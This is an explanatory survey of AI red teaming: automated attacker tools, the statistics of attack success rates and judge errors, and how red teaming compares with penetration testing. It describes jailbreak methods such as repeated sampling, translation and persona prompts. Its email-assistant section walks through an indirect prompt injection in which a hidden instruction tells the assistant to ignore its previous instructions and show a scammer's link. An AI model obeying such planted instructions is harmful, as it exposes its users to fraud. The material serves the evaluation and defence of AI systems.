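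In September 2026 Scale tested six models with 1,849 human-written prompts. The prompts covered eight kinds of attacker capability, from reconnaissance to data theft, and 20 tactics for getting a model to cooperate. A language model judged the responses, recording a violation when one was both meant for use in an attack and specific enough to act on.

The highest rate was 44%, or roughly 810 violations, and came from an open-weight model (one whose internal numbers anyone can download). The closed models, which people can use only through the developer's service, all stayed below 16%. The best two stayed below 1%, or at most 18 violations each.

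Grading errors are unlikely to explain a gap this wide between the open-weight model and the best closed ones. However, the 44% is the result of a single model, the worst of the six, so other open-weight models may do better. Each prompt was a single message, so the test did not cover attacks that build up over several messages. A model could also reach 0% by refusing everything, so the rates are hard to interpret without knowing how many legitimate requests each model refused. The judge's yes-or-no verdict is much cruder than the two scores the company recommends. For more realistic testing, Oathout and colleagues advise giving the model tools to write and run code, and having security experts judge what it builds.

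They argue that refusing a basic question about port scanners protects nobody, because an attacker can ask a more permissive model. The argument is persuasive for knowledge that is easy to find elsewhere, but much weaker for advanced help that only the best closed models can give.

### Models that attack other models

Writing test prompts by hand takes a long time. In 2022, Ethan Perez and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind used a model to write them, as described in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*. Their system had an attacker, a target and a judge, and most automated red teaming still uses these parts.

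The attacker was a language model with 280 billion parameters, which the researchers asked to continue a list of questions to ask someone. It wrote 500,000 different questions. The target was a chatbot built on the same model. The researchers trained a smaller model on crowdworkers' labels for the Bot-Adversarial Dialogue conversations, then used it instead of crowdworkers to judge the chatbot's replies. It labeled 18,444 replies as offensive, about 3.7% of the total.

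The researchers then used these successes to improve the attacker. In the most aggressive version, they rewarded it whenever the judge found a reply offensive. More than 40% of its questions then drew an offensive reply, over ten times the earlier rate, but 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible". The chatbot tended to reply offensively to questions about being invisible, so the training had steered the attacker toward them, and a developer would have learned mostly about that one fault.

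The automated attacker's questions were also less often offensive than those of human testers, with researchers classing 2.3% of its first batch as offensive, compared with 36% of the crowdworkers' opening questions. The attacker had therefore found many polite questions that drew offensive replies from the chatbot. In other searches, the chatbot revealed private information from the training data and gave out real phone numbers as its own. Perez and colleagues presented their method as a complement to manual testing.

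They also warned about mistakes by the judge. A person can check the replies it flags and discard false alarms, but probably nobody will ever find the failures it misses, because nobody is going to read the roughly 480,000 replies that passed.

Later systems added a feedback loop. The attacker sends a prompt, the target answers, and the judge scores the answer. The attacker then uses the answer and the score to write a better prompt, and the cycle continues until an attack succeeds or the attacker runs out of attempts. The attacker can repeat this hundreds of times overnight, but the judge still determines which attempts count as successes.

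### What the tools automate

Several free tools now automate parts of this work. Microsoft's red team built PyRIT, which began as a collection of scripts for individual jobs. According to *PyRIT* (Lopez Munoz, Minnich and colleagues, 2024), the tool supplies sets of prompts, converts them into other forms, such as ciphers, translations or images, and sends them to the target. It then scores the answers and stores every conversation. Testers can combine these parts, for example by having one model conduct a long conversation with another while a third judges it.

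The team demonstrated PyRIT on Gandalf, a game from the security company Lakera. Players try to coax a password out of a chatbot at each of ten levels, and the protection gets stronger at each level. PyRIT obtained the first four passwords using GPT-4o as the attacker. The game was a convenient test for automation because a password is either right or wrong.

The testing tool garak, supported by the chip company NVIDIA, is modelled on a network scanner. It has a large collection of probes, each aimed at one kind of weakness, and detectors that check the model's answers (Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues, 2024). One probe tests whether the model, when asked for programming help, recommends software packages that don't exist. This is a security problem because an attacker can publish a malicious package under the invented name and wait for people to install it. The detector looks up each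 name in a public register, which is a fairly reliable check.

Other garak detectors search the answer for telltale phrases. Derczynski and colleagues acknowledge that such searches catch only known problems, so the tool also uses trained classifiers for harder cases such as insults. After each run, garak produces a report that lists the most successful probes first in each category. In *Red team your AI model with garak*, a guide for the software company Red Hat, Aracan (2026) recommends garak to a company that has just built an internal chatbot and wants a first scan on hardware it already owns.

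Promptfoo is an open-source tool aimed more at application developers. The developer describes what the application is for and chooses the risks to test. Promptfoo then generates suitable probes, has a model grade the answers, and can repeat the test whenever the application changes. For the poster shop, this could automate much of the final round, when the tester repeats the earlier questions after a repair.

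CSET examined 23 tools, including PyRIT and garak. It classed garak with the tools that run a fixed set of prompts, which are convenient but cannot adapt to the target's replies. Most of garak's probes work this way, though it also includes an attacker model that does adapt. More than half of the 23 tools used AI judges. CSET found no tool with a built-in way for people to score answers, and no discussion in the documentation of how reliable the AI judges were. A team can easily get a precise percentage from such a tool without knowing how often the judge was wrong.

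### Where people are still needed

Bullwinkel and colleagues rely heavily on PyRIT but insist that it should not replace people, for several reasons. An AI judge can recognise hate speech but is less reliable in medicine, cybersecurity or the chemistry of weapons, where Microsoft has had to call in specialists. Ideas of harm differ between cultures, while most AI research takes place in Western settings and most training data is in English. Existing tests measure harms that someone has already defined, so people must notice new ones, as Microsoft's team did when it began to study models' ability to persuade. *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* (2025) adds that the field has no standard measure of success, so someone has to judge whether the testing itself is any good.

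Since then, automated attackers have improved a great deal. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 people at 30 challenges on Crucible, a practice site owned by the security company Dreadnode. Users who automated at least part of their work on a challenge solved it 69.5% of the time, compared with 47.6% for those who worked only by hand. On some of the more creative challenges, however, the people who succeeded by hand were about five times faster.

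The comparison probably exaggerates the benefit of automation. Users chose their own methods, and people who can write a program to attack a model are likely to be more skilled to begin with. The researchers also had to work out afterwards who had used automation, partly from the number of requests. They labelled sessions with more than 1,000 requests as automated and those with ten or fewer as manual, so someone who gave up after three tries usually counted as a manual failure. More than half of the automated group had mixed the two methods. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) describes a similar problem with open contests, where many weak attempts by beginners can lower the human average. It also points out that an automated attempt costs far less than a human one, so success per attempt is a poor basis for comparison.

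By 2026, models could do more of the testing on their own. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) describes an agent that plans and runs the tests while a person sets the overall direction. It also cites a set of 70 challenges, of which the best models solved up to 61% by themselves.

The strongest evidence comes from OpenAI's *GPT-Red*, in which Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) trained an attacker against several defending models that were learning at the same time. They mainly wanted it to find prompt injections. In earlier training against only one defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow set of tricks, much as DeepMind's had done with invisibility. With several defenders, it had to look for each one's particular weaknesses.

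The researchers then took scenarios from a 2025 contest in which people had hidden instructions in material that an AI agent would read, and replaced the human attacks with new ones written by GPT-Red. An ordinary model, GPT-5.5, did about as well as the people when it could submit only one attack and could not practise on the target. GPT-Red, which could practise, succeeded in many more scenarios than either. It also devised a kind of attack that was new to its makers, although another group discovered it at about the same time. CSET's earlier judgement that generative AI struggles with the creativity red teaming requires now looks out of date for hidden-instruction attacks.

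OpenAI also used GPT-Red's attacks to train its next model, GPT-5.6, and then repeated the contest scenarios. This time GPT-Red succeeded in fewer than 4% of its attempts. Some of that improvement may be specific to GPT-Red's attacks, though the old human attacks also failed on GPT-5.6.

These results do not address all of Microsoft's reasons, because in each case somebody had already set the goal and a way to check it. On Crucible, the attacker had to obtain a secret or complete some other defined task, and GPT-Red had to make an agent take a particular forbidden action. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that people may still find scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red would miss. For example, training an attacker to extract passwords would not lead it to test how a chatbot treats a grieving user.

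Specialists also still work on the difficult subjects. In October 2026 Scale AI published a test of whether models give dangerous help with chemistry that has both peaceful and harmful uses. According to *Introducing DualChem* (Sehwag, 2026), US government experts helped decide what the test should cover and how to categorise its questions. A model can now produce any number of chemistry questions, but an expert still has to decide which answers would matter to someone making a weapon.

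Culture and personal background are harder to assess. In *PersonaTeaming*, Deng, Jha and colleagues (2026) tried to simulate them by telling an attacker model to write as a particular person. Without a persona, its attacks succeeded 15.3% of the time on average across six models. The rate rose to 25.7% with a made-up "historical revisionist" persona, but fell slightly below 15.3% with a stay-at-home mother or a yoga instructor. The researchers found that everyday details, such as age and family life, mostly made the prompts more varied, while a stated motive made them more successful. They also warned that the personas can be stereotypes and fall far short of real experience.

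They then had 11 professional AI testers write their own personas and work with the generated prompts. All of them were surprised by some of the results and said they would not have thought of those directions themselves. Several used an unrealistic suggestion as the starting point for a better attack. The study was small and did not measure how many extra faults the testers found, but it suggests that automation can widen a person's search as well as speed it up.

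People also influence an automated test through the instructions they write for it. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, took instructions from five real exercises, including Anthropic's request to "make the AI behave badly", and rewrote them for different harms and levels of detail. They gave the 45 versions to the same attacker model and ran about 22,500 attacks on five targets. Attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time when the instructions included examples and 14.4% when they did not. The success rate was 15.1% when the instructions defined the harm and 18.7% when they did not. These comparisons are uncertain because the examples and definitions came with the five original texts, which also differed in other ways.

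The evidence is better on how precisely the instructions named the harm, because the researchers varied this deliberately. On GLM-5.2, the largest of the five targets, a general instruction to look for physical harm succeeded 13.9% of the time. When the instruction asked for directions to make a particular poison, the rate fell to 5.3%, apparently because the model was better guarded on that subject. A team that tested only for the poison would have missed the weaknesses that the same attacker found with the general instruction.

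## Counting successful attacks and what the count can show

The attack success rate is the share of attempted attacks that the judge counts as successful. If a tester sends 1,000 adversarial prompts and the judge counts 20 of the replies as successes, the rate is 2%. Researchers use these rates to argue that one model is safer than another, that a repair worked or that a new attack beats an old one. But the rate for the same model can change a great deal depending on what counts as an attempt, how many tries are allowed and who judges the replies.

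The poster shop's test of its chatbot is an example. The tester asked 40 questions 25 times each and got 31 wrong answers, 24 of them to the question about sale items. Suppose the other seven came from seven different questions. The tester could then report any of these figures:

| What the tester counts | Result |
|---|---|
| Wrong answers, out of all answers | 31 of 1,000, or 3.1% |
| Questions with at least one wrong answer | 8 of 40, or 20% |
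| Questions with a wrong answer every time | 0 of 40, or 0% |

Published studies of jailbreaks often count in the second way. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that this makes the name misleading, because the rate is the share of goals the attacker reached, not the share of attacks that worked. If the goal is to get instructions for a phishing website, an attacker who succeeds on the fiftieth try counts the same as one who succeeds on the first.

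The right count depends on the threat model. *The Great Pretender* (2026) distinguishes attacks that succeed on at least one try from attacks that succeed on every try. An attacker who wants instructions for a weapon can keep asking and needs only one good answer, but reliability matters more to one who hides an instruction in a single email and may get only one chance. If a prompt works 90% of the time, at least one of five tries will almost certainly succeed, but all five will succeed only 59% of the time.

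### Repeated tries

Suppose that each try succeeds with probability p, and that the tries are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't affect the others. Each try fails with probability 1 − p, so k tries all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The probability of at least one success is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt has a 2% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts is about 87%. A researcher could truthfully report either figure as the success rate for the same prompts and the same model.

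That calculation assumes that every prompt has the same chance of success. If half the prompts succeed 4% of the time and the other half never do, the average is still 2%, so a test with one try per prompt could not tell the two cases apart. After 100 tries, however, about 98% of the first half have succeeded at least once, so the overall figure is about 49%. Whenever prompts differ, a forecast based on the average will be too high. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) therefore treats each prompt as having its own unknown probability of success. The formula also fails when an attacker learns from each refusal, as automated attackers do, because the tries are no longer independent.

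Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, measured the effect of repetition on Llama 2, a chat model with 7 billion parameters. They sent it 50 harmful requests once each, with no jailbreak, and none of their three judging methods counted a success. They then sent the same requests 100 times each, with an ordinary amount of randomness, and a language model acting as judge counted at least one success for half of them. A researcher who checked the answers by hand found at least one success for about 42%.

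The manual check was informal and the model is small, so these percentages may not apply to current products. But the experiment shows that a model can refuse a request on the first try and still comply in one or more of the next 99. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that safety training may make harmful answers rare without ruling them out.

The number of tries can also change which attack looks best. Nguyen and colleagues used another small model, Vicuna, to compare an attack that wraps the request in layers of science fiction with one that keeps rephrasing it. The science fiction attack got one answer per request and succeeded on 32% of requests, while the rephrasing attack could generate up to 25 answers per request and succeeded on 64%. When the researchers allowed each attack at most five answers, the success rate rose to 66% for science fiction and fell to 16% for rephrasing. The new limit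 also cut the rephrasing attack's starting points from five to one, so the number of answers may not explain the whole reversal.

### Judge errors

This section has so far assumed that the judge is always right. Suppose instead that the true success rate is 2%, and that the judge correctly flags 90% of successes but also wrongly flags 3% of failures. Out of 10,000 replies, 200 are real successes, and the judge flags 180 of them, along with 294 of the 9,800 failures. The tester reports 474 successes, or about 4.7%, which is more than twice the true rate, and 62% of them are false. The judge classifies about 97% of the replies correctly, but its false alarms outnumber its correct hits because there are far more failures than successes.

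In general, if t is the true rate, c the share of successes that the judge catches and f the share of failures that it wrongly flags, the tester should expect to report:

c × t + f × (1 − t)

A tester who knows c and f can estimate the true success rate by subtracting f from the reported rate and dividing the result by c − f. In the example, this gives (4.74% − 3%) / (90% − 3%), or 2%. When successes are rare, a small error in f can change the corrected rate a lot. If the tester used 2% for f instead of 3%, the corrected rate would be 3.1%, and with 4%, it would be 0.9%.

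False alarms distort the count much more when each prompt is tried many times. If a model never gives a harmful answer, but a judge wrongly flags 3% of its replies at random, then after 100 tries per prompt the judge will have flagged at least one reply to about 95% of the prompts. This safe model will look almost defenceless. Real judges tend to make the same mistake about similar replies, so the effect is probably smaller in practice.

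*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found the problem in a real comparison of attacks. One of them, Best-of-N, makes small random changes to a prompt and can send up to 10,000 versions of it. It was the most successful attack by the automated judge's count, but the least successful once the researchers corrected for false alarms.

The same study checked four automated judges against 6,642 human labels and found them, on average, only slightly better than a coin flip. To save work, the researchers asked people to label only replies that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful, which left out most of the plain refusals that any judge gets right. The result therefore applies to doubtful cases and does not mean that judges are wrong about half of all replies. It still matters because an attack success rate counts the flagged replies.

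*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) tested judges on 596 replies that people had labelled. A classifier trained for the task caught 97% of the replies that people considered harmful, and about 84% of the replies it flagged were harmful. Three general chat models were also mostly right when they flagged a reply, but they caught between 6% and 65% of the harmful ones. A low attack success rate could therefore mean that a model is safe or that the judge missed nearly all the harmful replies. Adding one sentence of refusal before a harmful reply also reversed the chat models' verdict between 39% and 88% of the time.

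Judges sometimes disagree because they use different definitions of success. Nguyen and colleagues translated harmful requests into Scots Gaelic, Hmong, Zulu and Guarani, sent them to three models and judged the answers in three ways.

| How the judge recognised a success | Success rate of the translation attack |
|---|---|
| The answer contained no stock phrase of refusal | 96.0% |
| A trained classifier scored the answer as risky | 62.7% |
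| A language model found the answer specific and convincing | 2.7% |

The researchers read 50 of Vicuna's answers and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. The phrase search counted these as successes because they contained no refusal, though they would not have helped anyone. The classifier's success rate was not always higher than the language model's. For the science fiction attack, it was zero, compared with the language model's 37%. A reader therefore cannot correct for the choice of judge by assuming that one kind always gives higher rates than another.

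*Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (2026) concludes that a reported success rate can depend more on the judge than on the attack, and proposes a judging method that avoids false alarms even if it misses some real successes. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026), which compares six judging methods, counts partly successful jailbreaks as successes. Both choices are reasonable, but they would give different rates for the same replies.

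### When two rates can be compared

Chouldechova and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, ask when a difference between two attack success rates shows anything about the models or the attacks. They compare the problem to a medical trial. If 65% of patients on a new drug are alive after two years and 40% of patients on the old one are alive after three, the figures don't show that the new drug is better, however many patients took part, because they measure survival over different periods.

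They set two conditions for a fair comparison. The rates must estimate quantities worth comparing, and the test must measure those quantities accurately. To meet the first condition, researchers have to state exactly what counts as success, which range of harmful requests their prompts represent, and what the attacker can do, including how many tries the attacker gets.

A well-known jailbreak study reported an 89% success rate for a method that samples many answers under different settings, against 31% for an attack that calculates a string of characters to add to the prompt. However, the sampling method had 392 chances to succeed with each request, while the other attack had one. A prompt that works only 1% of the time would have a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries. The sampling method may be better, but the two success rates can't show this because the attacks had different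 numbers of tries.

Chouldechova and colleagues then tested how much repetition alone could explain. They gave a 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 the study's 100 harmful prompts, using 49 settings for how the software picks each next word. They collected 49 answers for each prompt at each setting, about 240,000 in all. With one try per prompt, the success rate stayed near 20% under almost every setting. When they counted a prompt as successful if any of its 49 answers at a given setting succeeded, the rate rose as the settings became more random.

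The extra randomness lowered the chance of success for many prompts but raised it from almost zero to a small chance for others. These changes roughly cancelled out in the single-try average but not over 49 tries, because a prompt with a 2% chance per try succeeds at least once about 63% of the time. Much of the increase in vulnerability that the original study attributed to certain settings came from counting the best of many tries.

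Chouldechova and colleagues also looked at a large comparison of 17 jailbreak methods, which had given each method about 50 tries per request but had sent the plain requests only once. On the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, the plain requests succeeded 31% of the time and the best jailbreak 88%, while most of the other methods stayed below 60%. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent each plain request 50 times, at a setting that made the model's responses very random, 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. Many of the elaborate methods may therefore have added little to what an attacker could get by repeating the plain request.

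The 83% also calls for some caution. Chouldechova and colleagues used a different judge from the original comparison, so they do not claim that plain requests nearly match the best jailbreak. High randomness can also make a model write nonsense, and Nguyen and colleagues found that judges sometimes count nonsense as success. Still, the experiment is a strong reason to require any new jailbreak to beat plain requests given the same number of tries.

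Even with equal numbers of tries, a test can fail the second condition if its prompts are not really harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues took the ten requests about political activities from the same comparison and checked them against OpenAI's rules. Complying with one request would clearly have broken the rules, seven were borderline and two were clearly harmless. Several only asked whether the model could produce campaign material, so a model could answer yes without producing any. A high success rate on such questions is weak evidence that a model is unsafe. Concluding that a model is weaker on politics than on violence is also risky, because nobody has checked that the two sets of requests are equally difficult.

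Using the same judge throughout does not guarantee a fair comparison either. In one example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two models both give harmful answers half the time, and the judge is right about 80% of each model's answers. Yet it reports a harmful-answer rate of 46% for one model and 60% for the other. This happens if the judge catches 76% of the first model's harmful answers and wrongly flags 16% of its safe ones, but catches 90% and wrongly flags 30% for the second model. A difference in writing style alone could cause this. The same problem could affect a comparison of one model before and after a repair, because retraining may change how it phrases refusals. They recommend measuring the judge's errors separately for each model and each attack.

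### How instructions change the result

The instructions testers receive also affect the rate. Before running the experiment described in the previous section, Feffer and colleagues reviewed 228 earlier exercises and methods, 38 using human testers and 190 automated. The instructions differed in 13 ways, including whether they defined harm, how long they were (a single line in some cases, more than 500 words in others) and how much time testers had (30 minutes in some exercises, two weeks in others). Instructions for people usually opened with the aim of the exercise and often listed things testers must not do, while instructions for AI attackers tended to assign a role and often told the model to disregard ethical limits.

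Two exercises could therefore test the same system for the same harm but ask testers to do almost entirely different things. The review probably missed some of this variety, because it covered only public reports, and some of those withheld their instructions or didn't describe them.

The experiment's 45 sets of instructions covered three kinds of harm at three levels of detail. The researchers discarded failed responses, which left 20,812 of the 22,500 attacks to analyse. The judge, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored each response from 1 to 10, and a score of 6 or more counted as a successful attack.

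| Harm named in the instructions | General harm | Narrower type | One specific example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of autonomy | 19.2% | 18.9% | 15.3% |
| Physical harm | 14.6% | 13.1% | 12.5% |
| Psychological harm | 20.7% | 16.0% | 22.7% |
| All three | 18.3% | 16.1% | 17.3% |

More detailed instructions lowered the success rate for autonomy and physical harm, but the most specific instructions worked best for psychological harm. Feffer and colleagues think precise instructions focus the attacker's search, which raises the success rate if the target is weakly guarded and lowers it if the target is well guarded or too narrow. An organiser therefore cannot assume that attackers will find more failures with more precise instructions.

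Instruction length had the strongest statistical association with success. Short instructions succeeded 18.0% of the time, medium ones 14.9% and long ones 19.2%, but short instructions did better than long ones once the analysis adjusted for other differences. Short instructions may let the attacker draw on its existing knowledge, while long ones may supply useful material. But the researchers did not vary length deliberately, so something else about the instructions may explain the pattern, as with examples and definitions.

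Changing the kind of harm typically changed the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24, and changing the target model changed them by about 1.31. These factors would raise a 17% success rate to about 20% and 21%, respectively. Feffer and colleagues conclude that the kind of harm matters nearly as much as the choice of model. That may hold only for similar models, because all five targets came from two developers, Mistral and the maker of the GLM models. The choice of model would probably matter far more with a wider selection, since success rates in Scale AI's cyber misuse test ranged from under 1% to 44% across six models.

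The experiment also used an AI model to simulate testers following the instructions, whereas all five original exercises used people. This limits what it can show about human testers, who might get bored, avoid a distressing subject or ask the organiser what an instruction means. The AI attacker's first prompts failed, so the researchers had to add an automated method that kept improving them, and the results partly reflect that method. They repeated the experiment with a more advanced commercial model and found the same patterns, with more successes when it attacked and fewer when it was the target. This makes it less likely that the findings were peculiar to one weak attacker. Feffer and colleagues still say that simulations cannot replace studies with human testers.

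### What a failed attack proves

One confirmed successful attack proves that a failure is possible. Chouldechova and colleagues call this use of red teaming an "existence proof", and it doesn't require a success rate. If the poster shop's chatbot tells even one customer that sale items can never be returned, the shop knows it has a problem, even if it doesn't know how often the problem occurs.

A failed attack proves much less than a successful one. After 100 failures in a row with the same prompt, a tester can be about 95% confident that its true chance of success is below 3%, assuming that the tries were independent and the judge missed no successes. That may not be low enough, because a prompt with a 1% chance of success would fail all 100 tries about 37% of the time, yet an attacker who tried it 300 times would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

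Those calculations apply only to the prompt that the tester used. A hundred failed role-play prompts are little evidence of how the model would respond to the same request in an image or spread over ten messages. An exercise also cannot rule out harms that testers were not told to look for, so the shop's test for false answers about returns does not show whether a customer could talk the chatbot into a discount.

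Failed attacks are evidence of how much work an attacker would need. The British government's AI Security Institute tests advanced models, partly by looking for universal jailbreaks, which are general ways around a model's safety rules. According to the government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the time its testers needed to find one rose from minutes to several hours between generations of models, a roughly 40-fold increase. They still found a way past the protections of every system they tested. A tester who gave up on the newer model after an hour might have called it secure. A report of failed attacks should therefore state how long the testers tried, which methods they used and what access they had.

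A refusal is also weaker evidence if the model suspected it was being tested and behaved better than it would in ordinary use. This is a particular concern now because several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening, according to the AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

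## How AI red teaming differs from a penetration test

A company that makes an AI email assistant might hire both a penetration tester and an AI red teamer before launch. Each morning, the assistant reads the user's new messages, opens the attachments and writes a page summarising what has arrived and what needs an answer. It can read the mailbox but cannot send, delete or buy anything.

### Two tests of the same assistant

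The penetration tester looks for ways to reach data or machines that should be off limits. Users have to sign in, so the tester tries to get in without a password. The assistant holds a digital key to every user's mailbox, so the tester checks whether those keys appear in error messages or log files. When a user opens a summary, the web page requests it from the server by number. The tester changes 5001 to 5002 to see whether the server returns another user's summary.

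Attachments are another way in, because the assistant needs other software to open them, and old versions of that software often have known flaws. Bullwinkel and colleagues found such a flaw in a generative AI application that processed videos using an outdated version of FFmpeg, a free video converter. Microsoft's testers scanned the application's services and uploaded a malicious playlist, a type of file that tells a program where to fetch the parts of a video. Because FFmpeg ran inside the network, an attacker could use it to contact internal servers that outsiders could not reach directly. The developers updated FFmpeg and cut it off from the network. An ordinary penetration test could have found this flaw, but a tester who only typed prompts would have missed it.

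Some leaks also lie outside the model. Bullwinkel and colleagues mention a flaw in GPT-4 and Microsoft Copilot that let an eavesdropper reconstruct encrypted answers from the lengths of the pieces of text the services sent. The developers had to change how they transmitted the answers, because safety training could not have fixed the flaw.

The AI red teamer focuses on what the assistant writes. One test is an indirect prompt injection, which Bullwinkel and colleagues use to explain their method. A scammer sends the user an email with a hidden instruction telling the assistant to ignore its previous instructions and show a malicious link. If the user clicks the link, the scammer may steal data or install harmful software.

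Other tests don't involve a scammer. The red teamer might send a long message about a contract to see whether the summary leaves out the deadline, or repeat the test in Polish to see whether the summaries get worse. They might also send a message in which a friend hints at suicide, to see whether the assistant leaves out the hint because it is looking for tasks and appointments.

Suppose that the penetration tester finds one fault and the AI red teamer finds two, and that each tries every fault 50 times. Their reports might contain these findings:

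| | Penetration test: someone else's summary | AI red team: a scammer's link | AI red team: a missing deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the tester did | Changed the number in a request | Hid an instruction in an email | Sent a long email with a deadline near the end |
| What happened | The server returned another user's summary | The summary contained the tester's link | The summary left out the deadline |
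| How often | 50 of 50 tries | 14 of 50 tries | 6 of 50 tries |
| Cause | The server does not check who owns a summary | The model followed text in an email as an instruction | Unknown |
| Who could trigger it | Anyone with an account | Anyone who can email the user | Any sender, by accident |
| Suggested repair | Check ownership before returning a summary | Remove links from summaries and retrain the model | Show every sentence that contains a date beside the summary |

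*Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (Allahbakhsh, Bahari and Attar Raouf, 2026) lists the minimum a report should contain for findings like the scammer's link. Much of it would be familiar to a penetration tester, including the attacker's access, the steps of the attack, the damage and the fix. But the report must also state what the system is supposed to achieve, how the attacker influenced the model and why the resulting behaviour defeats the system's purpose. If the behaviour varies, the tester should give the number of trials, success rate, model version and settings.

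### What each tester counts as a failure

The targets of AI red teaming and penetration testing overlap a good deal. Companies usually give a penetration tester a list of servers and accounts, and an AI red teamer a model or a finished product, but some attacks involve both kinds of target. In one Microsoft operation, the two kinds of testing were hard to separate. The testers wrote prompts in a language with little training data to learn which internal functions an application could call. They then planted instructions that made the model write a script using those functions, and ran the script to take users' private data.

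AI red teaming and penetration testing differ in what they count as a failure. A penetration tester usually checks the system against rules about who may do what. For example, if the owner of account 5001 may not read the summaries of account 5002, any request that returns one is a failure. But a summary can be wrong in many ways without breaking such a rule. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) notes that security red teams have mainly been concerned with harm to organisations, such as lost money or reputation, while AI systems also raise concerns about people's mental health and about society.

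Allahbakhsh and colleagues want to widen the definition of penetration to cover some of these failures. Under their definition, an attacker has penetrated an AI system if they can make it behave in a way that defeats one of its stated objectives, even without breaking into anything. In one of their examples, an attacker plants instructions in a document that is later read by an AI assistant for a company's security staff. The assistant then marks a serious incident as minor, so no analyst looks at it. The attacker achieves this without compromising any server or password.

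This only works if somebody has written down objectives precise enough to test, such as "no summary may contain a link that the user could not see in the original email" rather than "the assistant should be trustworthy". A penetration tester can often skip this step because a system's access rules already exist.

Even the wider definition leaves out failures that involve no attacker. Allahbakhsh and colleagues would class the missing deadline as a "non-security model failure" and leave it to the people who check the product's quality, but Microsoft's AI red team imitates ordinary users as well as hostile ones. Such failures can do damage even though nobody has attacked the system. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) points to two incidents in which lawyers submitted court documents citing cases that a chatbot had invented, harming themselves, their clients and the courts.

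### Three unknowns about a harmful output

Bullwinkel and colleagues say that when a prompt produces a harmful output, testers often do not know how likely that prompt or a similar one is to do so again, why it happened, or whether the output really counts as harmful. They argue that conventional security flaws, by contrast, are usually reproducible, explainable and easy to rate for severity.

More tries would partly resolve the first unknown. The scammer's link appeared in 14 of 50 summaries, or 28%, but with so few tries the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 17% and 42%. More tries would narrow that range, but only for this one wording, and a real scammer would probably try several. The penetration tester faces much less uncertainty here, because a server that fails to check the owner of summary 5002 will almost certainly fail to check the owner of summary 5003.

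The cause of a failure is harder to establish in AI red teaming. A penetration tester can show the developer the line of code that fetches a summary without checking who asked for it. The AI red teamer knows in general terms why hidden instructions work, but nobody can say why this email succeeded 14 times and failed 36 times, or what exactly made the model drop the deadline. The developer therefore cannot easily predict which other emails will cause trouble.

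The developer of an AI model has all its internal numbers but usually can't read the cause of a particular answer from them. Sinha and colleagues point out that conventional software can be opaque too, for example when a company does not release its source code. That makes it opaque to outside testers, but the company can still search the code for the mistake.

The third unknown is whether an output is harmful and, if so, how harmful. In their 2024 survey, Feffer and colleagues call a risk "consentive" if people agree on what it is and how dangerous it is, and "dissentive" if they may not. A leak of private information is consentive, while hate speech is dissentive because people define it differently. Of the 104 research papers they classified, 69 dealt only with dissentive risks and 19 only with consentive ones. They argue that this leaves too little attention for harms nobody would accept.

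Feffer and colleagues acknowledge that the line between their categories is less clear than their labels make it seem. They class material for phishing, which uses fake messages to steal passwords, as consentive, meaning unacceptable in any situation. But many companies send fake phishing emails to their own staff as training. Most penetration testers avoid this problem because the client decides in advance what is off limits.

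How bad an output is depends on what the product can do with it. On the scale that Allahbakhsh and colleagues propose, the scammer's link would probably be a medium-severity finding, because it misleads the user, who can still decide not to click. If the assistant could also send email, the same hidden instruction might make it forward private messages to the scammer, and the finding would be high-severity. The developer of the underlying model may not know which products will use it. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and AI Security Institute discussed reports of jailbreaks in September 2025, and one open question they listed was how to judge severity without knowing that context, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*.

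### Repair, retest and skills

Adding an ownership check fixes the first fault in the email assistant, and the penetration tester can confirm this by repeating the request for a few accounts.

Retraining the model to resist hidden instructions is less conclusive. The link might now appear in 1 of 50 summaries instead of 14 of 50, but a differently worded instruction could still work. Sinha and colleagues describe many weaknesses in AI models as unpatchable, meaning that nobody knows a general fix. Researchers have studied the altered pictures that fool image classifiers for more than ten years, with little progress in making the classifiers robust.

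Conventional security has a few problems like this. Spectre is a class of flaws in modern processors that the industry considers unpatchable in general. The Border Gateway Protocol, which directs traffic between the networks that make up the internet, is insecure by design, but too many networks depend on it for it to be replaced. Security teams block the attacks they know about, make new ones harder to carry out and add other layers of protection. Sinha and colleagues recommend the same approach for AI, with systems designed to stay safe even when the model fails.

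For the email assistant, this could mean a few lines of ordinary code that remove every link from a summary before the user sees it. The model might still follow the scammer's instruction, but the user would have no link to click. A penetration tester could check this repair like any other. The repair would not solve the whole problem, because the scammer could tell the assistant to show a phone number instead.

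The missing deadline needs another kind of retest. If the developer retrains the model to mention deadlines, the red teamer has to count how many it still leaves out and check whether it now invents any. Showing the original sentences beside the summary may be more reliable, though it partly defeats the purpose of a summary.

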